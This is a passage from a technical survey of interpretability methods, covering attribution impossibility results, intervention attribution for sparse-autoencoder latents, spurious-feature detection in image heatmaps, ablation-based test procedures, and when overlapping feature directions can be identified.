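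The theorems do not rule out every prediction. Setting $x$ to the baseline lowers the output by 1 in all three models, which matches the relevance of $x$. For any model that adds up one function per input, a complete and linear method correctly predicts the effect of replacing an input with the baseline. The prediction fails when inputs interact, as in the product $x_1 x_2$, where removing either factor lowers the output by more than that factor's Shapley value.

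Very small changes are another exception. The plain gradient, which is not a complete method, predicts the effect of a small enough step on a smooth function. In the table, it even predicts the move to 1.5 correctly, because all three functions are straight between 1.5 and 2, but it is wrong about $F_B$ and $F_C$ for the move to 0. Restricting the class of models also helps. If a developer knows that the model is a straight line, a relevance of 1 over a distance of 2 implies a slope of 0.5, which determines the effect of every change.

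Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then querying the model directly. For one change to one input, this takes two evaluations. To estimate how often a random change within some range lowers the output, a developer can draw random changes and count how many do. About 18,400 draws are enough to estimate the proportion to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, by a standard bound for random samples (Hoeffding's inequality). This takes little compute for a small image classifier but a lot for a large language model. Bilodeau and colleagues find that once the task is defined concretely, repeated evaluation can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

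### Observational scores and intervention attribution

Developers who work with language models often use another kind of score to choose what to change. A sparse autoencoder gives them thousands of learned directions, called latents, which they rank by how closely each latent's activation follows some behaviour across ordinary prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, call such scores observational because they come from watching the model without intervening. Examples include correlations, differences between class averages and linear probe coefficients.

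In one example, Google's Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

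As an alternative they define *intervention attribution*, which starts from the planned edit:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\big]$$

$H$ is the activations on a prompt, $F(H)$ is the output (here, the log-probability of the answer), and $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the intervention makes to the activations. The gradient measures how the output changes with a small change in each activation, and the average is over prompts. For steering, $\Delta$ is a fixed multiple of the latent's direction, while for ablation it subtracts the latent's own contribution and so differs from prompt to prompt. The calculation takes one backward pass per prompt.

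Observational scores cannot in general determine $\alpha$. Suppose a developer has two prompts with activations $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ and outputs 1 and 3. Both $F(h) = h_1$ and $F(h) = h_1 + 5 h_2$ fit these data, so any score calculated from the data is the same for both functions. But adding 1 to the second activation changes the output by 0 under the first function and by 5 under the second. The data can't show which is right because $h_2$ doesn't vary between the prompts. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, which compared at most eleven prompts at a time, almost all of the steering edit was typically in directions in which the prompts didn't vary. More prompts would cover more directions, but a gradient computed from the model itself resolves the ambiguity without them.

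#### Why probes and interventions disagree

A linear probe can also produce a prediction for an intervention. The developer fits a straight line that relates the output to the latent's activation and multiplies its slope by the average edit. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, $\rho(\Delta)$, and prove that its distance from the intervention attribution splits exactly into three terms:

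$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

The term $s$ is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts instead of the average slope at each prompt. The term $c$ arises when activations that vary together in the data do not change together in the intervention. This can happen when the intervention edits a word position that the probe doesn't read. The term $e$ arises when the edit's size and the model's sensitivity vary together, which is possible for ablations but not for steering by a fixed amount.

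Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The table adds the average change that the intervention really causes.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Actual change | Cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $h^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | $s = -2$ |
| Two identical activations | $h_2$ | Add 1 to $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | $c = 1$ |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $h^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | $e = -0.5$ |

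In the second row, the probe assigns $h_1$ an effect that its copy produces. In the last row, the probe predicts the actual change correctly, while the attribution is twice the actual change. Intervention attribution is a first-order estimate, so it is inaccurate here because the function is curved and setting the activation from 2 to 0 is a large change. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the gradient predicts effects better than the probe in real models.

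#### Results in four language models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, adding numbers and continuing a pattern. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured the effects of interventions on another 1,755.

| Model | Median size of attribution relative to probe coefficient | Ablation sign predicted by gradient | Ablation sign predicted by probe |
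|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The last two columns cover single-latent ablations that had some effect on the output. Guo and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, so it is stronger evidence than the parts of the study they added after seeing the aggregate results.

The probes' hit rates are below the 50% expected by chance, but this doesn't mean that probes usually get the direction wrong, because a prediction of no change also counts as a miss. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable attribution while the probe predicted practically no change, nearly always because the probe reads only the last position of the prompt and the latent was never active there. Probes that averaged over positions avoided most of these misses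 but still overstated the effects overall.

How accurately the gradient predicted the effect of steering depended on the step size. At a quarter of a standard deviation of the latent's reading, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly. At a step matched to the latent's highest observed activation, it still predicted the direction of the effect correctly for nearly all latents. At five times that step, the measured effect of most latents differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. Developers who steer strongly therefore need to measure the effect at the strength they intend to use.

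Ablating sets of up to ten latents chosen for high attribution changed the output more than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task. Compared with a more elaborate observational method that accounts for dependence between latents, attribution did better on average in three of the four models and worse in Gemma-2-2B. A latent that strongly affects the answer may also affect many other outputs, and this comparison did not measure those effects.

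These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems. Intervention attribution uses the gradient at the model's actual activations, and the gradient is not a complete attribution method. Its predictions are good for small steps and get worse for large ones, as with $F_B$ and $F_C$. The theorems also concern the worst-case model in a class, whereas Guo and colleagues report medians and hit rates for four particular models. Like the theorems, their result about observational scores involves two functions that produce identical evidence but respond differently to an intervention.

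### What drives high scores in images

An attribution can also be high because of how the picture looks. Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighted watermarks even for networks trained without them, in an experiment designed to separate several explanations. If scores reflected what the network had learned, they should have been highest for networks trained on data where most dogs and few cats had the watermark. If suppression drove the scores, networks trained with the watermark on half of each class should also have given it high relevance. If novelty drove the scores, only networks that had never seen the watermark should have given it high relevance.

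The measurements fit none of these well. In all three groups, the watermarked area received about twice the picture's average relevance when the mark was present, and about the average when it was absent. Whether the mark had been informative in training made almost no difference. Novelty had a larger effect. The networks trained without watermarks gave them the most relevance, which is the reverse of what a developer looking for a learned shortcut would want. Including these networks in the comparison raised the share of the variance that training explained from at most 3% to between 8% and 31%, depending on the method.

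Clark and colleagues then inverted the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but with one version of LRP and a gradient-based version of SHAP, the bright watermark now lowered the relevance of its area. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for networks trained with watermarks. Its formula suggests a reason, since it multiplies the average slope by $x_i - x_i'$. With a baseline of zero, pixels with large values therefore get larger scores than pixels with small values and the same slope. Deconvolution and a second version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, probably because they respond more to its edges.

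A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. The networks had to tell 15,000 pictures of animals from 15,000 pictures of vehicles, and in one version of the training data half the animal pictures were darker and half the vehicle pictures brighter. Networks trained on that version clearly relied on lightness, since their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer associated with the class. Yet for every method except deconvolution, the share of relevance on the lightness channel depended mainly on the brightness of the test picture, rising for bright pictures and falling for dark ones regardless of the training data.

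Clark and colleagues used one common type of convolutional network and the default settings of each method, so other combinations may do better. In their experiments, though, changing the test data revealed the shortcut immediately, while the heatmaps hardly revealed it. The accuracy tests also showed that networks trained with the watermark on half of each class needed no repair. These networks performed equally well on pictures with and without the watermark, at an AUROC of about 0.89, although their heatmaps highlighted it too.

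### Finding a spurious feature without knowing what to look for

Before these experiments, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had already asked whether explanations help a developer who has no particular feature in mind. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dog breeds, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class. To establish that a network really relied on the added feature, they measured a *spurious score*:

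$$\mathrm{SC}_j = P\big(\text{prediction with the feature added is } j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without it is not } j\big)$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the feature in training. A network counted as relying on the feature if adding it switched more than 85% of such predictions to $j$, and as normal if this percentage was below 10% for every feature and class.

Heatmaps revealed the tag and the stripes if the test picture contained them and the developer knew what to look for. They were less effective for the blur, and they also highlighted features in networks that did not rely on them. When the test pictures lacked the feature, no method could conclusively distinguish networks that relied on it from those that did not. This is consistent with the discovery of the horse tag, because a fifth of the horse pictures contained the tag and its location was easy to see.

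Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Participants who had not been told about possible spurious features did not detect the problem, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, heatmaps showed no evidence of helping. Only an explanation based on concept activation vectors did, and only for visible features.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They trained 100 networks with a spurious feature and 100 without, then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier could use heatmaps from networks it had not encountered to answer correctly 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe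 and 72% for noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the picture lacked the feature and came from a class not associated with it, accuracy was only 59% to 69%.

This result is of limited use to a developer with a single suspect model. The classifier learned from many networks with known defects, and a developer who could build such a collection would already know which feature to test. The spurious score, which Adebayo and colleagues needed only to set up their experiment, is more practical. A developer who suspects a feature can test it directly by adding it to inputs and counting how many predictions change.

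### A test procedure

A useful test begins with a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. The developer writes down which unit, direction or patch to ablate, what value will replace it, which output to measure and which inputs to use. If the replacement is the baseline of a complete attribution, the predicted change is the negative of the relevance. For other edits, it is the gradient multiplied by the edit. It helps to decide in advance how much error is acceptable, such as the wrong sign on no more than one input in ten.

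The next step is to ablate each feature separately and record the measured change,

$$M_i = F(x \text{ without } i) - F(x)$$

along with the change from an edit of the same size in a random direction or in another part of the picture. If the random edit has a similar effect, the model may simply be reacting to unfamiliar activations or pixels.

Pairs come next, because single ablations miss features that depend on each other. For two features that raise the output, the developer calculates

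$$I_{ij} = M_{ij} - M_i - M_j$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the change when both are absent. The result is zero if the effects simply add up, positive if the features work only together, and negative if each can stand in for the other. Common attribution scores cannot replace this step. As *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes, integrated gradients assigns a change in the output to single features without separating the interactions. Ten features form 45 pairs, so testing them all on 200 inputs takes 11,000 edited runs, including the single ablations, and 200 unedited ones.

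Finally, the developer repeats the ablations on inputs that lack the feature. The layer with the two overlapping directions $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ shows why a correct prediction isn't enough. With both features active, the gradient predicts exactly the drop of 3.2 that projecting out $f_1$ causes, although part of that drop comes from $f_2$. The damage to $f_2$ becomes visible only on an input without $f_1$. The developer can also add a suspected spurious feature to these inputs, as in the spurious score.

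| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is right, but the error grows with the size of the edit | The output curves between the two points | Measure at the size of the planned edit |
| High score, little change alone, large change in a pair | Either feature can produce the effect without the other | Treat the two features together |
| High score, little change alone or in any pair | The score follows a conspicuous structure or a correlation, or several other features can stand in | Ablate larger groups before dropping the feature as a target |
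| Score near zero, large change | Opposite contributions cancel in one score, or the gradient is flat at this input | Split the unit or patch into smaller parts |
| Two features each cause a large change, and removing both adds little | The features work only in combination | Don't expect to remove one and keep the other's effect |
| The output also changes on inputs without the feature | The edit reaches other features, or the replacement value is itself unusual | Try another replacement value, then another direction |
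| The output changes as predicted, but errors increase although the feature has no association with the label | The feature is a suppressor | Leave it in the model |

Several causes can be present at once, so the table is only a starting point for diagnosis. The last row also requires labeled data, while the others require only the model's outputs.

An attribution that passes the test on one model may fail it after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, considers two strongly correlated inputs that are equally useful for predicting the label. For every model that gives more relevance to the first, there is an equally accurate one with the roles reversed, and in simulations their ranking flipped in close to half the comparisons. A developer who retrains such a model to reduce its use of one input should repeat the single and paired ablations on the new model, starting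 with the other input.

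## When mixed relevance can be separated

A developer who wants to remove one feature and keep the others has to know how strongly each feature is active. As before, the activations $a$ are a sum of feature directions $f_i$ with strengths $x_i$, and the model computes its output with the weights $w$:

$$a = \sum_i x_i f_i, \qquad w \cdot a = \sum_i x_i \, (w \cdot f_i)$$

The relevance of feature $i$ is then $x_i (w \cdot f_i)$. The developer can read the weights $w$ from the model, so separating mixed relevance means finding the right directions $f_i$ and strengths $x_i$. Several sets of directions and strengths may fit the same activations unless certain conditions hold.

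### Known directions, no more than the layer has dimensions

Separation is exact if the developer knows the direction of every feature and no direction is a weighted sum of the others. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $F$, only one set of strengths fits:

$$x = (F^{\top} F)^{-1} F^{\top} a$$

This generalizes the dual vectors that separated two overlapping features earlier. A layer with 768 dimensions can have up to 768 such directions, and all of them can be active at once.

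Separating mixed relevance requires a complete list of feature directions. In the earlier example, with $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and weights $w = (2, -1)$, the vector $d_1 = (1, -0.75)$ measures the strength of $f_1$ correctly. But the model might also have a third feature, $f_3 = (0, 1)$, that the developer doesn't know about. When only $f_3$ is active, $d_1$ gives $f_1$ a strength of −0.75 instead of 0. Trying to remove $f_1$ then adds 0.75 of it to the activations and raises the output from −1 to 0.5.

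Directions that are almost parallel are also a problem, because small errors in the activations become large errors in the strengths. For two directions of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, each dual vector has length $1/\sin\theta$. This length is 1.25 for $f_1$ and $f_2$, which are 53 degrees apart, but 5.8 at an angle of 10 degrees.

All of this assumes that a feature has a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines that assumption indirectly, using steering vectors, which developers add to a model's activations to encourage a behaviour. The study used 36 data sets on the behaviour and personality of an assistant model, Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two groups well. Braun concludes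 that steering is unreliable when one direction approximates the behaviour poorly. A correlation across data sets doesn't prove this cause, but both measurements take little effort to make before an intervention.

### More features than dimensions

With $f_3$ on the list, the layer has three features in two dimensions, so infinitely many sets of strengths fit each activation vector. The table shows three of these sets for $a = (1.6, 0.8)$.

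| Reading | Relevance of $f_1$ | Relevance of $f_2$ | Relevance of $f_3$ | Output | Output without $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 + f_2$ | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| $1.6 f_1 + 0.8 f_3$ | 3.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| $2.67 f_2 - 1.33 f_3$ | 0 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Many methods exclude the last row because they don't allow negative strengths. Running the rest of the model on these activations can't distinguish the remaining two rows, because the activations are identical in both. The developer would have to check whether the input contains what $f_2$ stands for or what $f_3$ stands for.

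The ambiguity disappears if few features are active and their directions are nearly orthogonal. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, derived a bound that uses only $\mu$, the largest overlap (absolute cosine) between any two directions. If a reading uses $k$ features and

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

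then every other reading of the same activations uses more.

The difference between two readings of the same mixed relevance is a combination of directions that sums to zero. Suppose $p$ directions of length 1 cancel in this way, and $f_1$ has the largest coefficient in absolute value, $c_1$. The other $p - 1$ directions must cancel $c_1$ along $f_1$, but each contributes at most $\mu |c_1|$ there. So $(p-1)\mu \ge 1$, or $p \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. Two readings with $k$ features each involve at most $2k$ directions, so if $2k < 1 + 1/\mu$, the readings must be the same.

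In the example, $f_2$ and $f_3$ overlap most, so $\mu = 0.8$ and the bound is 1.125, which guarantees recovery only when a single feature is active. If the activations are $(0.6, 0.8)$, the only reading with one feature is $f_2$. But $0.6 f_1 + 0.8 f_3$ gives the same activations, and if those two features produced them, the sparsest reading is wrong. The bound therefore helps only a developer who has reason to believe that few features are active.

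Finding the sparsest reading by trying every subset of features takes far too long. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews two faster methods. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one direction at a time, always the one that reduces the remaining error most. Basis pursuit minimises the sum of the absolute strengths. Both find the sparsest reading whenever the number of active features is below Donoho and Elad's bound.

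Above the bound, the two methods can disagree. For $(1.6, 0.8)$, basis pursuit returns $f_1 + f_2$, whose strengths sum to 2, compared with 2.4 for $1.6 f_1 + 0.8 f_3$. Matching pursuit starts with a tie, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ reduce the error equally. It ends with $1.6 f_1 + 0.8 f_3$ if it takes $f_1$ first, and with $f_1 + f_2$ if it takes $f_2$ first.

#### What the bound means for a real layer

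The more features a layer holds, the more some of them have to overlap. For $m$ features in $n$ dimensions, Bruckstein and colleagues give the lower limit

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m - n}{n(m - 1)}}$$

With 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.033, so the bound guarantees recovery for at most 15 active features. Sparse autoencoders of this size often use more, and the Pythia-160M experiments described below use 40.

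But recovery can still succeed beyond the bound, which is based on the pair of directions that overlaps most and assumes that every pair overlaps that much. If the directions are random, any 768 of them are linearly independent, so a reading with up to 384 features is the sparsest one. That result requires exact activations and doesn't provide a fast way to find the reading. With noise, recovering sparse strengths is unstable in general, but *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) proves that it becomes stable when the features are sparse enough and the directions are suitably arranged.

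Developers usually read a feature with a single vector, such as a concept activation vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that for this linear reading to work, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of the number of active features. Linear growth is enough for methods that may use any function of the activations. The paper also clarifies that a feature's direction must be nearly orthogonal to the vectors that *read* the other features, but may overlap with the other features' directions. In the two-feature example, $f_1$ and $f_2$ overlap by 0.6, yet $d_1$ is exactly orthogonal to $f_2$.

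### Unknown directions

Usually the developer has no list of directions and must find them from unlabelled data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

The simplest case has two independent features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

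$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and have the same distribution as $z_1$ and $z_2$. Any process that generates pictures from $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be rewritten to generate the same pictures from $u_1$ and $u_2$, so the pictures contain no evidence for one pair over the other. A developer who finds $u_1$ and sets it to zero changes both original features, and $z_1$ becomes $(z_1 - z_2)/2$.

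The theorem covers all independent features with a probability density, because one can stretch each feature until it follows a normal distribution, rotate as above, and undo the stretching. Locatello and colleagues note that separation may still succeed in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets whose true features were known. The random seed and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to tell without labels which models had separated the features well.

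#### Assumptions that make the directions identifiable

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) work out which assumptions are sufficient to identify the features of a model that is already trained. They assume the activations are an invertible linear mixture of the features, so the layer must have exactly as many features as dimensions. Their theorems therefore do not cover superposition.

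| Method | Requirement for the features | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Directions at right angles |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, at most one normally distributed | None |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | Any distribution | Each feature affects different pixels |
| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | Any distribution | Features change the picture in orthogonal ways, and the relative sizes of these changes vary between pictures |

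DMA and IMA also require a model that ignores changes in the picture that no feature causes. ICA excludes normal distributions because of the rotation shown above. Leemann and colleagues illustrate IMA's requirement about varying sizes with a sky made of two features, "left sky" and "right sky". If both always affected the pixels equally, "upper sky" and "lower sky" would fit just as well.

The methods were tested on Shapes3D, a set of synthetic pictures of solid objects, with pairs of features such as floor and background colour made to correlate. The score is 1 when each direction matches exactly one feature. DMA scored best in 11 of 12 combinations of model and feature pair, improving on the model's own axes by up to 29%. Its scores still lay between 0.51 and 0.75, and PCA made the separation worse every time. In a classifier trained on uncorrelated features, ICA reached 0.65 and DMA only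 0.37, but DMA did slightly better than ICA under strong correlation, so the choice of method should depend on how the features depend on each other. Even the best of these directions were partly mixed, so removing one could still damage other features.

Sparsity can identify directions even under superposition. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) proves a uniqueness theorem for dictionaries, meaning sets of directions with a rule for when each is active. The theorem assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ features, that the activations uniquely determine the features' strengths, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs among the possible inputs. Any other exact dictionary with the same number of directions and the same limit $K$ is then the same dictionary in a different order. A dictionary with fewer directions needs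 at least $2K$ features for some inputs. No training set comes close to covering every combination, since 4,096 features form more than $10^{96}$ groups of 40.

#### Stable directions with unstable strengths

People can agree on the feature directions and still disagree on the strengths. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. The three-feature example is a small case of this, since people who agree on $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ can still decompose $(1.6, 0.8)$ in two ways.

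Their check computes the eigenvalues of the matrix of overlaps between the directions of all features active in either of two inputs. If the directions are orthogonal, all eigenvalues are 1. For $f_1$ and $f_2$, they are 0.4 and 1.6. With $f_3$ included, they are 0, 1 and 2, and the zero means that the combination $0.6 f_1 - f_2 + 0.8 f_3$ cancels. The average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1 summarises the result, and is 0.36 for the pair and 0.67 for all three.

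Nelson and colleagues applied the check to sparse autoencoders with 4,096 directions and 40 active features, trained on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The standard autoencoder scored 0.18, while random directions would give about 0.10. When they trained it twice with different random seeds, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But only 40% of the features that either version activated on an input were active in both.

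Also allowing negative strengths raised this agreement to 63%. Then adding an overlap penalty improved the eigenvalue score, but agreement fell to 53% in Pythia while rising from 52% to 59% in DINOv2, an image model. The eigenvalue score therefore doesn't replace comparing two training runs.

### Features that occur together

Leemann and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. To separate darkness from the lantern, a developer needs dark pictures without lanterns and pictures of lanterns in bright surroundings. If two features always appear together and in the same proportion, the activations contain only the sum of their directions, so no method can separate the two.

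Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for both. The word works until the person has to describe a tree on its own. Their theory of learned dictionaries therefore requires each feature in every pair to occur without the other in at least a minimum share of cases. Nelson and colleagues also assume that no two features always occur together.

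#### When one feature depends on the other

It isn't enough if only one of the two features occurs alone. Suppose $f_2$ is active only when $f_1$ is, as "dog" is active only when "animal" is. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$x_1 f_1 + x_2 f_2 = (x_1 + \lambda x_2)\, f_1 + x_2\, (f_2 - \lambda f_1)$$

Both sides use two features that are active on the same inputs. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the direction $f_2 - \lambda f_1$ is $(0, 0.8)$, which points along $f_3$, so the two sides of this equation match the two readings of $(1.6, 0.8)$ in the earlier table. Even if the layer stores only two features, the developer cannot tell from such data whether "dog" has the direction $f_2$ or $f_3$.

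This makes no difference to a developer who only wants to know which inputs contain a dog. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary can recover when the general feature and the special one are active, under conditions on how their strengths vary. But the dog's direction matters for removal, because taking away the dog leaves an output of 2 if that direction is $f_2$ and 3.2 if it is $f_3$.

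An input with $f_2$ alone resolves the question. Its activations are $(0.6, 0.8)$, which take one feature to describe in a dictionary with $f_2$ and two in a dictionary with $f_1$ and $f_3$. Developers can sometimes create such inputs. For example, if a copyright tag appeared only on horse pictures, its direction would be ambiguous in the same way, and developers could paste the tag onto pictures of cars to get inputs with the tag but no horse.

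#### Partial correlation and dictionary size

Correlated features that also occur separately are easier to tell apart if the dictionary is large enough. *Feature Hedging* (2025), a study of small sparse autoencoders, uses two features, the second of which is active in 20% of cases when the first is active and in 10% when it is not. An autoencoder too narrow to represent both features mixed them when the penalty on active features was low, but learned the correct direction when the penalty was higher. An autoencoder with room for both features learned both despite the correlation.

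Other proofs assume that features rarely occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that an unknown number of features can be identified if each example contains only a few, different features seldom co-occur, and their directions overlap little. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery under extreme sparsity, where practically every input with an active feature has only one. This result explains why sparsity helps, but real inputs are rarely that simple, so it gives a developer little assurance about a particular model.

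Peng and colleagues allow more features per input and ask what a dictionary with too few directions learns. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, a dictionary of size $m$ recovers the feature when

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where the features are numbered from most to least common. In words, the feature has to be common compared with all the features that don't fit. The theorem doesn't give the constant $C$, so a developer can't calculate the necessary size. It does imply that rare features come last, which is unfortunate for anyone looking for a spurious feature that appears in few inputs.

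To test the theory, they trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on the outputs of two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. 26% to 59% of directions matched between dictionaries trained on different texts, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Many features therefore persist when the dictionary size or training data changes, although some small dictionaries split and later recovered general features.

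Persistence alone doesn't show that the directions are accurate enough for an intervention. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Projecting out a learned direction that far from the feature's true direction leaves 51% of the feature's strength along the true direction.

### Interactions

Correct directions and strengths are enough only if the effects of the features add up. Take $f_1$ and $f_2$ with the same weights as before, but suppose the model subtracts 2 from the weighted sum and applies a ReLU:

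$$F(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot a - 2)$$

The output is 0.4 when both features are active at strength 1, and 0 when only one is active. The developer can separate the activations perfectly but still can't divide the 0.4 between $f_1$ and $f_2$, because the joint term for the pair accounts for the whole output, as it did for the product of two inputs earlier.

A complete description needs a joint term for every pair of active features. Forty active features form 780 pairs, but a developer who wants to remove one feature needs only the 39 that include it, plus any larger groups that matter. If a spurious feature has a large joint term with a legitimate one, no choice of direction will remove the spurious feature and keep the part of the legitimate feature's effect that depends on both. The developer has to change how the model combines the two features or accept losing that part of the effect.

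### Conditions and checks

| Condition | How to check it | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The feature has a single direction | Compare activation differences between examples with and without the feature; they should point in similar directions | Removing the direction leaves part of the feature in place |
| The known directions are complete and linearly independent | Compute the rank of the matrix of directions, and test each reading on inputs that lack the feature | The reading includes other features, or several sets of strengths fit |
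| With more features than dimensions, few are active and their directions overlap little | Compare the number of active features with $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$; above the bound, compute the eigenvalues for features active in pairs of inputs | The same activations have several readings, and removal gives a different output under each |
| With unknown directions, the data have the structure that the method assumes | Test the method on features with labels; train it again with another seed and compare both directions and active features | The directions found may be mixtures |
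| Each feature occurs without the other | Count the inputs that contain only one of them, and create missing combinations where possible | The method merges the features, or the direction of one remains ambiguous |
| The effects of the features add up | Remove each feature alone, then both together | Removing one feature also removes the effect it has jointly with others |

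## Splitting an attribution by finding relevant subspaces

A developer can split a mixed heatmap if the model has a layer in which each concept has its own group of neurons. They first divide the output among the groups and then divide each group's relevance among the pixels. Real networks rarely have such a layer. The simplest solution is to treat the existing units of a layer as if they were concepts. Other methods search for better directions, either in the layer's activations or in the input.

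### Filtering the backward pass through chosen channels

In a convolutional image classifier, each filter responds to one pattern anywhere in the picture, and its responses form a map called a channel. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, assume for simplicity that each channel encodes exactly one concept. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), runs layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) backwards to a chosen layer and then passes on only the relevance of a chosen set of channels $\theta$:

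$$R_i(\theta) = \sum_{j \in \theta} \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

Below that layer, the ordinary rule propagates the relevance to the pixels. The filtered heatmaps of all channels add up to the standard heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues call it "a superposition of many different model-internal decision sub-processes", where "superposition" means a sum rather than features overlapping in a layer.

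A filtered heatmap shows where a channel matters but not what it stands for. Researchers usually work that out from the pictures that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the pictures in which the channel is most relevant to a class. In one layer of VGG16, several channels responded to a watermark on a picture of a safe. The pictures that activated these channels most suggested that they detect white strokes, while the pictures in which they were most relevant suggested that the model uses them to detect written characters.

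They then set the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark area of a single picture to zero, one after another, and concluded that the watermark had helped the prediction but had not been decisive. When they searched for other pictures in which one of these channels, number 361, had high relevance, they found similar watermarks in several classes, including whistles, mops and can openers. But the model also used the channel to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it would have impaired that recognition too. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting individual classes instead.

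A concept can also be spread over several channels. Four channels in a later layer of VGG16 all responded to buttons and keys, but differed in their relevance to the output classes. The two channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did the opposite. A developer who merged the four as redundant because their activations were similar would have removed a distinction that the model used.

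In a user study, CRP helped people judge whether a model relied on a feature they already knew about. Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to use a black border around the picture and another to ignore it, then showed explanations to 25 people per method. With CRP and its reference pictures, participants recognised 89% of the cases in which the border mattered and correctly judged that it did not matter in 73% of the others. With integrated gradients, the figures were 54% and 50%, close to chance, although these participants were the most confident. The study did not test whether CRP helps people find a feature they have not been told about.

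### The virtual layer and the relevance of a subspace

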